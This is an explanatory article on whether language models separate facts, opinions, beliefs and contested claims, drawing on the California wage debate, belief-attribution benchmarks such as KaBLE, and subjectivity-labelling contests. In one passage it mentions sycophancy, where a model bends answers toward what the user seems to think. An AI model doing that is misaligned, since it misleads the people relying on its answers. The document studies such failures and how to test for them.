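# Whether language models can tell fact from opinion and grasp context, and how far their answers can be relied on as true

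## Facts, opinions and contested claims, and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text and then, in further training, learns to answer questions and follow instructions. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that lets people chat with such a model, often with web search included. People ask assistants for the date of a battle, the meaning of a blood test or a verdict on a government policy, and assistants tend to answer them all in the same tone. The claims in these answers differ in epistemic status, meaning whether they are established, probable, disputed, one person's view or unknown. People who rely on an answer need its claims to be true, and they also need a way to tell which claims are settled.

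### One question, four kinds of claim

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers was a success. The assistant might answer: "California raised the fast-food minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024. Governor Newsom believes that the increase cost no jobs. Fast-food employment did not fall as a result. The policy has been a success." The four sentences sound alike, but a careful reader would treat them differently.

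The sentence about the pay rate is a factual claim because evidence could show it to be true or false. The California Department of Industrial Relations' notice for employers to post at work, *California Minimum Wage MW-2024 Supplement for Fast Food Restaurant Employees*, lists the rate as $20.00 an hour from April 1, 2024. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) gives the earlier rate as $16.00.

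The sentence about Newsom is a belief report, a statement that someone holds a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example "Galileo believes that the earth moves." Such a sentence is true if the person holds the belief, whether or not the belief itself is true. Outsiders have to go by what people say and publish, and on that evidence the report about Newsom looks sound, since the headline of the California Governor's Office press release *What Fox News won't report* (2026) includes "ZERO job loss". The report would still be true even if the increase had cost thousands of jobs.

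Without the words "Governor Newsom believes that", the statement is a contested claim, one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled or because their values differ. The evidence on jobs is unsettled. The governor's office was relying on a University of California, Berkeley, working paper in which Michael Reich found that average weekly wages rose 11 percent and employment did not fall, as Fortune (2026) reported. Clemens and colleagues, however, estimate that after two years fast-food employment was about 3.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

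Estimates of how California's $20 fast-food minimum wage affected employment depend on what California is compared with, because no one can observe what would have happened there without the increase. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, measures the effect as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each one percent rise in the wage. A conventional comparison gives −0.19, which implies a loss of about 1.3 percent of jobs given Dube's estimated wage gain of 7 percent. Reweighting the comparison group so that its earlier path matches California's shrinks the elasticity to −0.04, or a loss of about 0.3 percent of jobs. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the elasticity ranges from −0.29 to +0.26.

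The claim that the policy has been a success is an opinion, meaning a judgement that belongs to someone and that evidence alone cannot settle. In Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok found an estimate of about 18,000 lost jobs plausible. The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* replied that a slight fall in employment, if there was one, would not show that workers were worse off overall. Even if the two sides agreed on the job figures, someone would still have to decide how many raises make up for one lost job.

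A contested claim can therefore be about a matter of fact. The claim about jobs is currently disputed, but better evidence could settle it. People also disagree about whether the policy succeeded, partly because their values differ, so more data would only narrow that disagreement.

### Factual does not mean true

A factual claim can be false. If the assistant had put the new rate at $25, its claim would still have been factual, because the official notice could prove it wrong. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a 2018 survey of 5,035 American adults, used this definition. It asked people to call a statement factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not they thought it accurate. Amy Mitchell, the Center's director of journalism research, explained in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that people often take "facts"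 to mean statements that are unambiguously true, which was not what the survey was meant to measure. Not all researchers use the word this way. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models handle belief and knowledge, uses "factual" and "true" interchangeably, so a factual statement in that study is always correct.

Opinions in the everyday sense can also be true or false. In *Fact and Opinion*, Hutchins and Kelley (2023) describe a patient whose two doctors offer different diagnoses. The patient has to treat both as opinions, yet they cannot both be right. Hutchins and Kelley conclude that no single criterion separates fact from opinion. Factual statements rest on clearer evidence, allow more decisive proof and have wider agreement, but these are all differences of degree. The boundary also moves as knowledge grows, so by this standard the claim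 that the Earth goes round the Sun was once an opinion. On the narrower definition of opinion used above, the two diagnoses are contested factual claims, because a further test might settle them. This definition is more useful to someone reading an assistant's answers, because it separates disagreements that more evidence could resolve from those it could not.

In *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher John Corvino goes further and recommends giving the distinction up. He thinks people confuse it with several others, such as belief against reality and describing against evaluating, and that "That's just your opinion" mostly serves to stop a conversation. This is a good objection to using the label as a put-down, but it has less force against sorting claims to know what to ask for next. The pay rate calls for a document, the governor's belief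 calls for his own words, the job losses call for the rival estimates, and "success" calls for the standard that somebody is applying.

Many statements are hard to classify as either fact or opinion. Pew classified the claim that a $15 federal minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" as an opinion. Economists can study the effects of such a wage, but "essential" and "health" leave open what would count as proof. (Hutchins and Kelley recall a student who had learned at school that any statement with a number in it is factual, and who got most of Pew's statements wrong.) Pew also classified two statements as borderline. One was a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, which evidence can inform but not settle.

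Recommendations mix fact and opinion in another way. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a division from debate studies of propositions into fact, value and policy. "Other states should copy California" is a proposition of policy, and defending it requires factual claims about the wage's effects and a judgment about what matters.

### Two meanings of context

In ordinary speech, context means the circumstances an answer depends on, such as time, place, speaker, kind of text and purpose. In April 2024, "The minimum wage in California is $20" was true for fast-food workers but would have misled a warehouse worker, because the state's general minimum wage had not changed, according to the official notice. Context also determines what a word means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express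 doubt, gives the example of "glass", which means the contents in "I drank the glass" and the container in "I filled up the glass".

An apparent dispute can reflect a difference in circumstances. Reich put the price increase at about 1.5 percent. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, put it at 3.3 to 3.6 percent, but their figure covers all food bought away from home in four metropolitan areas, including food from full-service restaurants. An answer that omitted what each figure measures would make the disagreement look simpler than it is.

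Engineers use "context" differently, to mean the text a model is given when it answers, including the user's message, any documents and any search results. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model supports a context of up to 65K, or roughly 65,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. "Supplied material" is a less confusing name for this text. A model could have the entire wage notice in its supplied material and still give the warehouse worker the fast-food rate.

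### How an answer comes about

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and the steps used to build it. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, and details vary between products. At each step, information about whether a claim is fact, opinion or contested could be kept or lost. The problems described below are possibilities to test, and any given model may not have them.

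A language model is first trained to predict text. The program takes in a stretch of text, gives a probability to every token that might come next, and then adjusts its internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a somewhat higher probability. Ettinger and colleagues trained this way on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. The procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false, but it keeps the wording that surrounds claims, such as "the study found", "critics say" or a date. A model might learn a good deal from this wording, because it has to tell a scientist, a press officer and an angry commenter apart to predict how each will continue.

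Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages and expressions of certainty in several collections of text and found that their frequency varies by genre. The number 100 appears very often in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who are absolutely certain, while 50 is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in research papers. A model that learned these patterns might sound sure or unsure depending on the genre it was imitating, regardless of the evidence.

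Preparing the text can remove further traces, or restore some balance. Ettinger and colleagues deleted web addresses from the PDFs, which may separate claims from their sources. Their quality filter for web pages was trained largely on questions with explanatory answers as examples of good text, so a page that explained a false claim clearly could still score well. In one illustration, the top 5 percent of pages enter the training text seven times and the bottom 40 percent are left out. A later stage added 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer text made from Reddit, which could present one commenter's view as the answer. However, the team removed copies and near-copies, which cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion and should weaken claims that are prominent mainly because many sites repeat them.

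A model trained only to predict text will continue the text it is given. To make it answer questions, developers first train it to imitate example answers. They then train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make it more likely to produce the preferred kind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for these two stages, used 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. In a last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is trained to produce more like those that score well. Scores and preferences can come from human raters, other models or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result.

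If the examples include "economists disagree about this" where economists do disagree, and raters reward it, further training could teach a model to distinguish facts, opinions and contested claims better than its source texts did. But raters might prefer answers that sound confident. In three of the four collections of example answers that Ulmer and colleagues examined, words that strengthen a claim outnumber words that weaken it, although neutral or ambiguous words make up the largest group in most of the collections. Training a model to be concise, as Ettinger and colleagues did with one version of Olmo 3, could also lead it to drop phrases such as "according to a working paper". An automatic check needs a right answer to compare with, which exists for the pay rate but not for the success of the policy.

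Many assistants use retrieval. The assistant sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the supplied material, and the model writes its answer from these and what it absorbed in training. Retrieval can restore much of what training lost, such as a date, a named author, or a link the reader can open. It can also bring in a source's own overstatement. A search on the California wage could return the California Governor's Office release, which turns one working paper's estimate into a flat "no job loss" and lists press coverage by Fortune and Capital & Main. All of these rest on the same Berkeley study, so a model that counted pages would mistake one source for three that agree. The search could also return Marginal Revolution, whose figure of 18,000 jobs comes from an earlier version of a paper that Clemens and colleagues have since revised and retitled.

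### Six checks

Experimenters can test for such losses directly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares how models respond to the same information when it is presented as something learned and as something someone said. Every test of this kind needs an answer key, though, and the key depends on somebody's judgement. When Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked people to rate everyday statements for *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, nearly half of those who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it. A model may score poorly on borderline sentences only because the test's designer classified them differently, so results on clear cases deserve more weight.

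The six checks below bear on how far a reader can rely on an answer, though a model could pass all of them and still get the pay rate wrong. The checks matter more because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking and judging for oneself.

| Check | In the wage example | What failure would mean for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief against fact | Does the answer give the governor's belief as his, and treat the job losses as a separate matter? | Summaries of testimony or of a patient's account could misstate what people think, or pass their beliefs on as true. |
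| Opinion against fact | Does "success" come with the name of whoever judges it so, or with the standard applied? | The reader would have to pick out the verdicts unaided. |
| Circumstances and false premises | Does the answer correct someone who asks why California raised every worker's minimum to $20? | A fluent answer might belong to another year, place or trade, and a mistaken question would get a smooth reply. |
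| Weighing of sources | Does the research count for more than a press release about it? | The links under an answer would be no guide to its quality. |
| Contested questions | Does the answer include both the estimate of a 3.5 percent loss and the estimate of none? | The reader could take one side of a live dispute for the state of knowledge. |
| Stated confidence | Does the answer express more certainty about the pay rate than about jobs, and does certainty go with being right (calibration)? | An assured tone would not help in deciding which answers to verify. |

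## Testing whether a model separates what a person believes from what is true

An answer about California's minimum wage has to separate what Governor Newsom believes about jobs from what happened to jobs. Suzgun and colleagues wrote KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) to test whether language models can make this kind of distinction. They tried its 13,000 questions on 15 models for an October 2024 preprint and on 24 for their November 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The 24 include GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since surpassed all 24.

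### A question whose answer is always yes

According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, Suzgun and colleagues collected true sentences from ten subjects, such as history, mathematics and medicine, and checked them against sources like Britannica and NASA. They then changed a detail in each to make a false version, which gave 500 true and 500 false sentences. Each sentence goes into 13 templates, and the model answers yes, no or undeterminable. The table lists seven of the templates with the answers the team accepts.

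| Template | Accepted if X is true | Accepted if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that X? | Yes | No, undeterminable |
| I believe that X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No, undeterminable |
| I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that X. Do I really believe that X? | Yes, undeterminable | Yes, undeterminable |
| Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X? | Yes | Yes |
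| I know that X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No fixed answer |
| James knows that Mary knows that X. Does Mary know that X? | Yes | No fixed answer |

The central item is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" If X is "cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", the right answer is yes, because the speaker has just said so, and the medical evidence is irrelevant. The speaker might be joking or lying, but that applies whether X is true or false. A gap between a model's scores on true and false statements therefore measures how much the truth of X affects an answer that should depend only on the speaker.

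GPT-4o answered this item correctly 98.2 percent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares models released before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, with GPT-4o and later models. The earlier models were on average 38.6 percent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For the later group the figure was only slightly lower, at 34.3 percent. Individual models varied widely, though, and Llama 3.3 70B still confirmed 94.2 percent of false beliefs.

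When the word "really" was added to the question ("Do I really believe that X?"), Llama 3.3 70B's score on false beliefs fell to 63.6 percent. Since "undeterminable" also counts as correct there, the model was apparently denying outright in about a third of cases that the speaker held the belief. Dolan takes the drop as a sign of superficial pattern matching, though "really" might also have prompted the model to re-examine the claim, as it often does with people.

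When a false belief was attributed to James or Mary, the newer models confirmed that the person held it 95 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent when it was attributed to "I". A model that couldn't represent false beliefs would fail on James and Mary too, so something about the first person must cause the difficulty. People who write "I believe that X" to an assistant often want to know whether they are right, and training on helpful answers may have taught models to address that question.

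Ignorance of the facts also does not explain why models struggle to acknowledge false beliefs. Nature Asia reports that in plain fact-checking, newer models were 91.1 percent accurate on true statements and 91.5 percent on false ones, compared with 84.8 and 71.5 percent for older models. The newer models were 20 points better at detecting false statements but hardly better at acknowledging false beliefs.

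Knowledge differs from belief because nobody can know something false, which is why linguists call "know" a factive verb. Someone who says "I know that X" when X is false is wrong about X and also wrong to think they know it, since they only believe it. According to Dolan, the models checked or rejected such statements but rarely pointed out that the speaker could not have known them. On true statements, the models scored 92.1 percent when the words "I know" came first and 85.7 percent without such a cue. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on wording than on reasoning, although a person's claim to know something is also reasonable, if weak, evidence that it is true.

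If James knows that Mary knows that X, it follows that Mary knows X and that X is true. Gemini 2 Flash handled nested questions like this well, but several other models did not. Even when models answered correctly, their explanations were inconsistent. They sometimes reasoned that knowledge implies truth and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary know as irrelevant. The belief results are the more reliable part of KaBLE, because the benchmark has no fixed answer for a knowledge claim about something false.

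### The models did correct the false beliefs

Some reports reversed the main finding. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* opens with a summary in which all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". In the press release reproduced below that summary, the models do the opposite, correcting the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that assistants let falsehoods pass. That does happen, and sycophancy (bending an answer towards what the user seems to think) is one cause, but on KaBLE's central item the models were too quick to correct. The headline is also wrong, since KaBLE contains no opinions, only factual claims, half of them false.

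James Zou, the study's senior author, gave an everyday example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. According to Zou, the model will not say 10 percent, but will ask for more context and explain that the idea is a myth. The explanation is accurate but doesn't answer the question. A better reply would be that the user believes it is 10 percent and that this is a myth. KaBLE scores only the option a model picks, so it cannot measure how often an assistant would give that fuller reply in free conversation.

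Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* collected three expert reactions. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, who has occasionally done risk assessments for companies whose models were in the sample, wants models to recognize the speaker's state of mind before they check the fact. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia thinks that fact-checking by default undermines safe use in therapy and legal advice, and he calls on developers to act urgently. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid sees a structural weakness in all the models. He links it to research in which OpenAI blames models' tendency to make things up on tests that reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

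Haya Coll's link is loose. A model that debunks the 10 percent myth isn't guessing, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.2 percent, which does not fit a failure common to all models. Carrasco-Farré's diagnosis, that models check facts prematurely, has held up better.

### Answering the wrong question

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, call the problem task confusion. In their account, a model reads "Do I believe that X?" as "Is X true?" and answers that second question correctly. A model with no grasp of belief could make the same errors on KaBLE. To tell the two explanations apart, they kept the 1,000 sentences and varied the wording around them. They tested 10 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

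The test used 18 phrases that express belief or doubt. For each phrase, the gap is the accuracy on true claims minus the accuracy on false ones. Averaged over the 10 models, the gap was 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it was about −14, so accuracy was higher on false claims.

The reversal is the best reason to take task confusion seriously. Suppose a speaker doubts X, and the model checks whether X is true instead of what the speaker believes. If X is false, the check supports the doubt and the model will answer yes, which happens to be correct. If X is true, it will answer no, which is wrong. Task confusion therefore predicts higher scores on false claims when the verb expresses doubt, and the models did score 69.1 percent on false claims and 54.4 percent on true ones. An inability to attribute false beliefs would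 not produce that pattern.

The figure for "I vaguely remember" is harder to interpret. "Remember", like "know", usually implies that the claim is true, so answering "no" may be defensible when the claim is false. This doesn't apply to certainty, because people can be certain of falsehoods. Nguyen and Salim also tested "I am 80% confident" and similar phrases. On the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73 percent or above for every stated confidence level from 0 to 80 percent. At 100 percent, accuracy on false claims fell by between 18 and 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points.

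People react to such verbs as well. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 open-weight models with human readers and found that the word "thinks" makes both more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to someone. "Anna thinks the shop is open" tends to suggest that it is closed. A model that becomes less likely to accept a claim after "I believe" may have learned a real pattern in English and applied it where it doesn't belong.

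Nguyen and Salim then added one of three instructions to the prompt. The first required the model to check the facts before answering, the second let it choose whether to check them, and the third told it, "your job is not fact checking". All three also mentioned that the question was about the user's stated belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on false claims.

| Wording | No instruction | Checking required | Checking optional | Checking forbidden |
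|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

For the four ordinary belief verbs, making the check optional raised accuracy by 8.5 points, perhaps because the added sentence clarified the question. Forbidding the check raised it by another 24 points. Accuracy on true claims also rose, from 86.2 to 94.5 percent. One added sentence would not fix a lasting inability, and Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but often mistake it for another.

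The right answer in this experiment is always yes, so an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also raise the scores. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options and the results held, which rules out a preference for option (A) but not for the word "Yes". They suggest testing questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", where a habit of saying yes would cause errors.

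The averages again combine very different scores. On false claims, with the options in their usual order, Gemma 3 27B was right 97 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 93 percent, close to its score in the original study. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a newer model, scored 33 percent, but 96 percent when the instruction forbade checking. The small Llama 3.2 3B confirmed only 41 percent even of true beliefs, so it seems to have had trouble with the exercise as a whole. The models' release dates would not have predicted these scores.

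### Reasoning traces and internal signals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these traces show more directly what went wrong. Nguyen and Salim had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 traces by their main strategy. Its labels matched their own on 82.5 percent of a sample of 200. Fact-checking was the main strategy in 42.9 percent of the traces. When the claim was false, those traces led to the right answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the other traces.

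In one trace, the user believed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B correctly noted that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, but wrongly answered no to the question about the user's belief. Traces alone cannot prove that fact-checking caused the errors, because the questions that prompt it may also be harder. Stronger evidence comes from the tests in which the researchers used instructions to change the fact-checking directly.

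The evidence from attention is weaker. Attention is how a model weights earlier words as it produces the next one. In all 10 models, the share of attention on the claim was higher when the model got a false-claim question wrong, and in nine of them the difference was statistically significant after allowing for the length of the claim. Nguyen and Salim then artificially reduced that attention. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 59 to 71 percent on false beliefs, while its accuracy in judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 percent. None of the other nine models gained more than about a point. Several had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had plenty, and its score did not change. Heavy attention to the claim may be mostly a by-product of fact-checking.

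Another experiment supports the view that models can separate belief from reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave open models short stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then copied small slices of a model's internal activity from one story into another. One slice, which they call the value slot, held the colour. Replacing it changed the model's answer whether the question was about Anna or about the cup, so the slot did not record whether the colour was believed or real. Replacing a second slice, at the point where the model reads the question, switched the answer between the colour Anna believed and the real one, without bringing in any colour from the other story.

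If the value and the switch are separate, a model could represent both colours correctly and still output the wrong one, which is how task confusion would appear inside the model. Nobody has yet shown that this switch causes the errors in KaBLE. Steele and colleagues used third-person stories in which the text states the real colour, whereas the KaBLE errors involve first-person statements and facts the model learned in training. Steele and colleagues intervened on models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more, because the three models with 3 billion could not reliably work out what a character believes from what the character had seen.

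### When a belief passes for a fact

The reverse error would be to take somebody's belief as information about the world. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented false claims to 18 open models in 19 wordings. They counted a model as persuaded only if it then denied the true fact and affirmed the false claim. Belief reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive wordings, along with weak statements using "might". Orders such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and the tone people use with small children were among the most persuasive. Larger models were generally harder to sway than smaller ones.

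The models treated a claim as less credible when it was reported as someone's belief than when it was worded in most other ways, as a sensible listener would. They responded less sensibly to orders and baby talk, neither of which is evidence for or against a claim. The result is also a reason to keep the words "my brother believes" in a summary, because a second model that reads the summary without them will probably treat the claim as more credible than the first model did.

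Speakers often leave such words out, but a plain statement still tells listeners what the speaker thinks. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half takes back what the first half implied. Someone who is only reading a sentence aloud doesn't present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the paradox to test whether models understand what an assertion commits a speaker to. They tested 11 open-weight models and one proprietary model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

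When asked whether such sentences make sense, nearly all the models ranked them as people do, above a flat contradiction and below an ordinary sentence. The researchers then changed only the situation, having a pupil called Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add "but I don't believe that." With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the sentence 53 points more often than when Robin asserted it in her own voice. The same classroom setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points. Most of the models distinguished reading a statement aloud from claiming that it is true.

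Zheng and colleagues next asked how the models reach these judgements. In the theory they tested, a listener works backwards from the speaker:

P(state | words) ∝ P(state) × P(words | state)

The chance that Robin is in a certain state of mind, given her words, depends on how common that state is and how likely someone in it is to say those words. In separate questions, the researchers asked each model what Robin would say in each of 12 states and which states could explain a given sentence. The two sets of answers often conflicted. In one state, Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most of the models answered that she would say it is not safe, and would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that it is". But when given that sentence, they named this state as a possible explanation.

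Such mismatches became more common with reasoning switched on. Qwen 3.5 models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning traces, so they may have been recalling a textbook rule instead of working from the speaker's situation. Traces don't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Zheng and colleagues used only templated English sentences, but their result is still a reason for caution about any well-known test of belief. A model trained on text about KaBLE could learn that the answer is yes and still misattribute beliefs in an ordinary document.

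### Newer models

Haiku 5.5 is the only recent closed model in any of these experiments. Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard covers the 24 models from the original study, and Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which they note may behave differently. They also used only one benchmark and did not test longer conversations, where the effect of their instruction might fade after several turns.

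The nearest evidence on stronger models comes from FANToM, a 2023 test built on conversations that people join and leave, in which the model has to work out who knows what. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun on a fifth of the material. On the strictest measure, which counts a scenario only if every belief question about it is answered correctly, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5. GPT-4 had scored 12.3 in 2023. Part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and people may come from errors in the answer key. In one scenario a man greets Nina as Elena, but the answer marked correct assumes he knows who she is. FANToM asks about the beliefs of third parties, which the newer models tested in KaBLE already handled well, so these scores don't show how current models respond to "I believe".

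### A test to run at home

A reader can test a particular assistant in under an hour with ten pairs of sentences on settled matters. Each pair has one true sentence and one false one that differ in a single detail, such as "Pope Urban II called the First Crusade" and the same sentence with Urban III. The reader first asks "Is it true that X?" for each sentence and drops any pair the assistant gets wrong, because a fact can interfere with the answers about belief only if the model has it right. The reader then asks "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", followed by the same with "am certain" and with "seriously doubt", using a new chat with memory switched off for each question. The right answer to a few of the questions should be no, as in "James believes that X. Mary does not. Does Mary believe that X?"

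A reply that confirms the belief and adds that the claim is false counts as correct. With only ten pairs, a difference of one or two answers means little, but a gap as large as GPT-4o's would show up as three or four. If there is a gap, the reader can repeat the questions with an added sentence telling the assistant to report the stated belief without checking it. If the gap then closes, this suggests that the assistant misunderstood the task, and the sentence is worth adding to real requests. If the gap remains, or the assistant gives wrong answers about Mary, that is a reason not to use it to record what people think.

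Multiple-choice questions are very different from real work, so it also helps to give the model a page where several people make claims, some of them false, and ask for a summary. The summary should attribute each claim to the right speaker, using the right verb.

When a model takes notes, the likely harm is that it silently corrects what someone said. If a colleague said in a meeting that the contract ends in May, when it ends in June, the minutes should still record that the colleague said May. Otherwise nobody will find out why the team planned for the wrong month. Nguyen and Salim mention note-taking, recall and emotional support as uses where people may want a statement kept as they made it.

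A medical summary should include both a patient's mistaken belief and its correction. A patient who wrongly believes that a tablet caused a rash may have stopped taking it, and a summary that leaves out the belief hides the reason. A summary that records the belief as a finding could lead a doctor to withdraw a drug the patient needs. Telling the model not to fact-check would be risky here, because that can suppress a correction the patient ought to hear. It is safer to ask for two lists, one of what the patient believes and one of what the evidence supports.

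The choice of verb can decide a legal case. "She believed the brakes were faulty" describes a state of mind, whereas "she knew the brakes were faulty" also asserts that they were. A model that swaps the two verbs changes the evidence, and the weak results on knowledge make it worth checking for this error line by line against the transcript. Suzgun and colleagues use examples like these to argue that such errors are dangerous in medicine and law, but they did not measure errors in actual patient notes or testimony.

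## Checking whether a model presents opinion as fact

The answer about California's fast-food wage calls the policy a success without naming anyone who thinks so. To handle such a verdict well, a model has to recognize it as a judgement and attribute it to whoever made it, even when combining several sources into one answer. Researchers have tested these two skills separately, and a model that is good at labelling opinions may still fail to mark them as opinions when it writes.

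### Labelling sentences

In 2025 the CheckThat! Lab, a recurring contest in automated fact-checking, included a task in which teams' programs had to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Teams received sentences in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian. The final test added Greek, Polish, Romanian and Ukrainian, with no training examples in those languages.

The answer key records whether the writer is giving a view, not whether evidence could settle the claim. Human annotators produced it by following written rules. They label a direct quotation objective, however opinionated the speaker, because the journalist is only reporting what someone said. "'The policy is a triumph,' the governor said" is therefore objective. They label the writer's own speculation subjective, even if later events could prove it right, as with "This wage will probably cost thousands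 of jobs."

The contest scores programs by macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of sentences given that label that deserved it, and recall (R) is the share of sentences deserving the label that received it. The two combine into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a program can't score well by always choosing the more common label. One of the English sets has 362 objective and 122 subjective sentences. A program that labeled every sentence objective would be right 75 percent of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.43.

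In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) compared RoBERTa, a small model they trained on labelled sentences, with GPT-4o-mini, which they gave only instructions. The table shows their results for English.

| System | Precision on subjective sentences | Recall on subjective sentences | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
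| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt based on the annotation rules | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| The same prompt with six labelled examples | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini as two debaters and a judge | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Vote of five models, including RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With the short prompt, about two thirds of the sentences that GPT-4o-mini called subjective were labeled objective in the answer key. Much of this disagreement was over the definition of "subjective", since giving the model the rules raised its score by 0.12 and adding six examples raised it by another 0.10. The model may have been counting quoted opinions as subjective, which is a sensible reading of the word. RoBERTa made the opposite mistake, labeling 61 percent of the subjective sentences objective.

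Prompted models also did well in the official results. Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini the full list of 14 annotation rules and no examples, and came first in Italian with 0.810, against 0.694 for the organizers' baseline. Elbouanani and colleagues came a close second with a vote of several models, and won in Arabic with 0.688, against 0.590 for the runner-up. They think inconsistent labels in the Arabic data helped them, because such labels harm a trained classifier more than a prompted model. Trained classifiers were still competitive elsewhere. One that Sahitaj's team had trained on other languages came third in Romanian with 0.792.

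Some of the remaining errors occur because the sentences themselves are hard to classify. Sahitaj and colleagues examined 20 English sentences on which the annotators had disagreed. "What could possibly go wrong?" is an opinion only if the reader hears sarcasm. The phrase "bribed by a globalist billionaire" combines an accusation that evidence could test with a loaded description of the accused.

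People also find a similar task hard. In a 2018 survey, Pew Research Center asked Americans to sort five factual statements and five opinions. Among Democrats, 78 percent classified at least three of the five factual statements correctly, as did 68 percent of Republicans. Scripps News reported that only 26 percent of all adults got all five right. Someone guessing at random would get at least three right half the time, and all five about 3 percent of the time.

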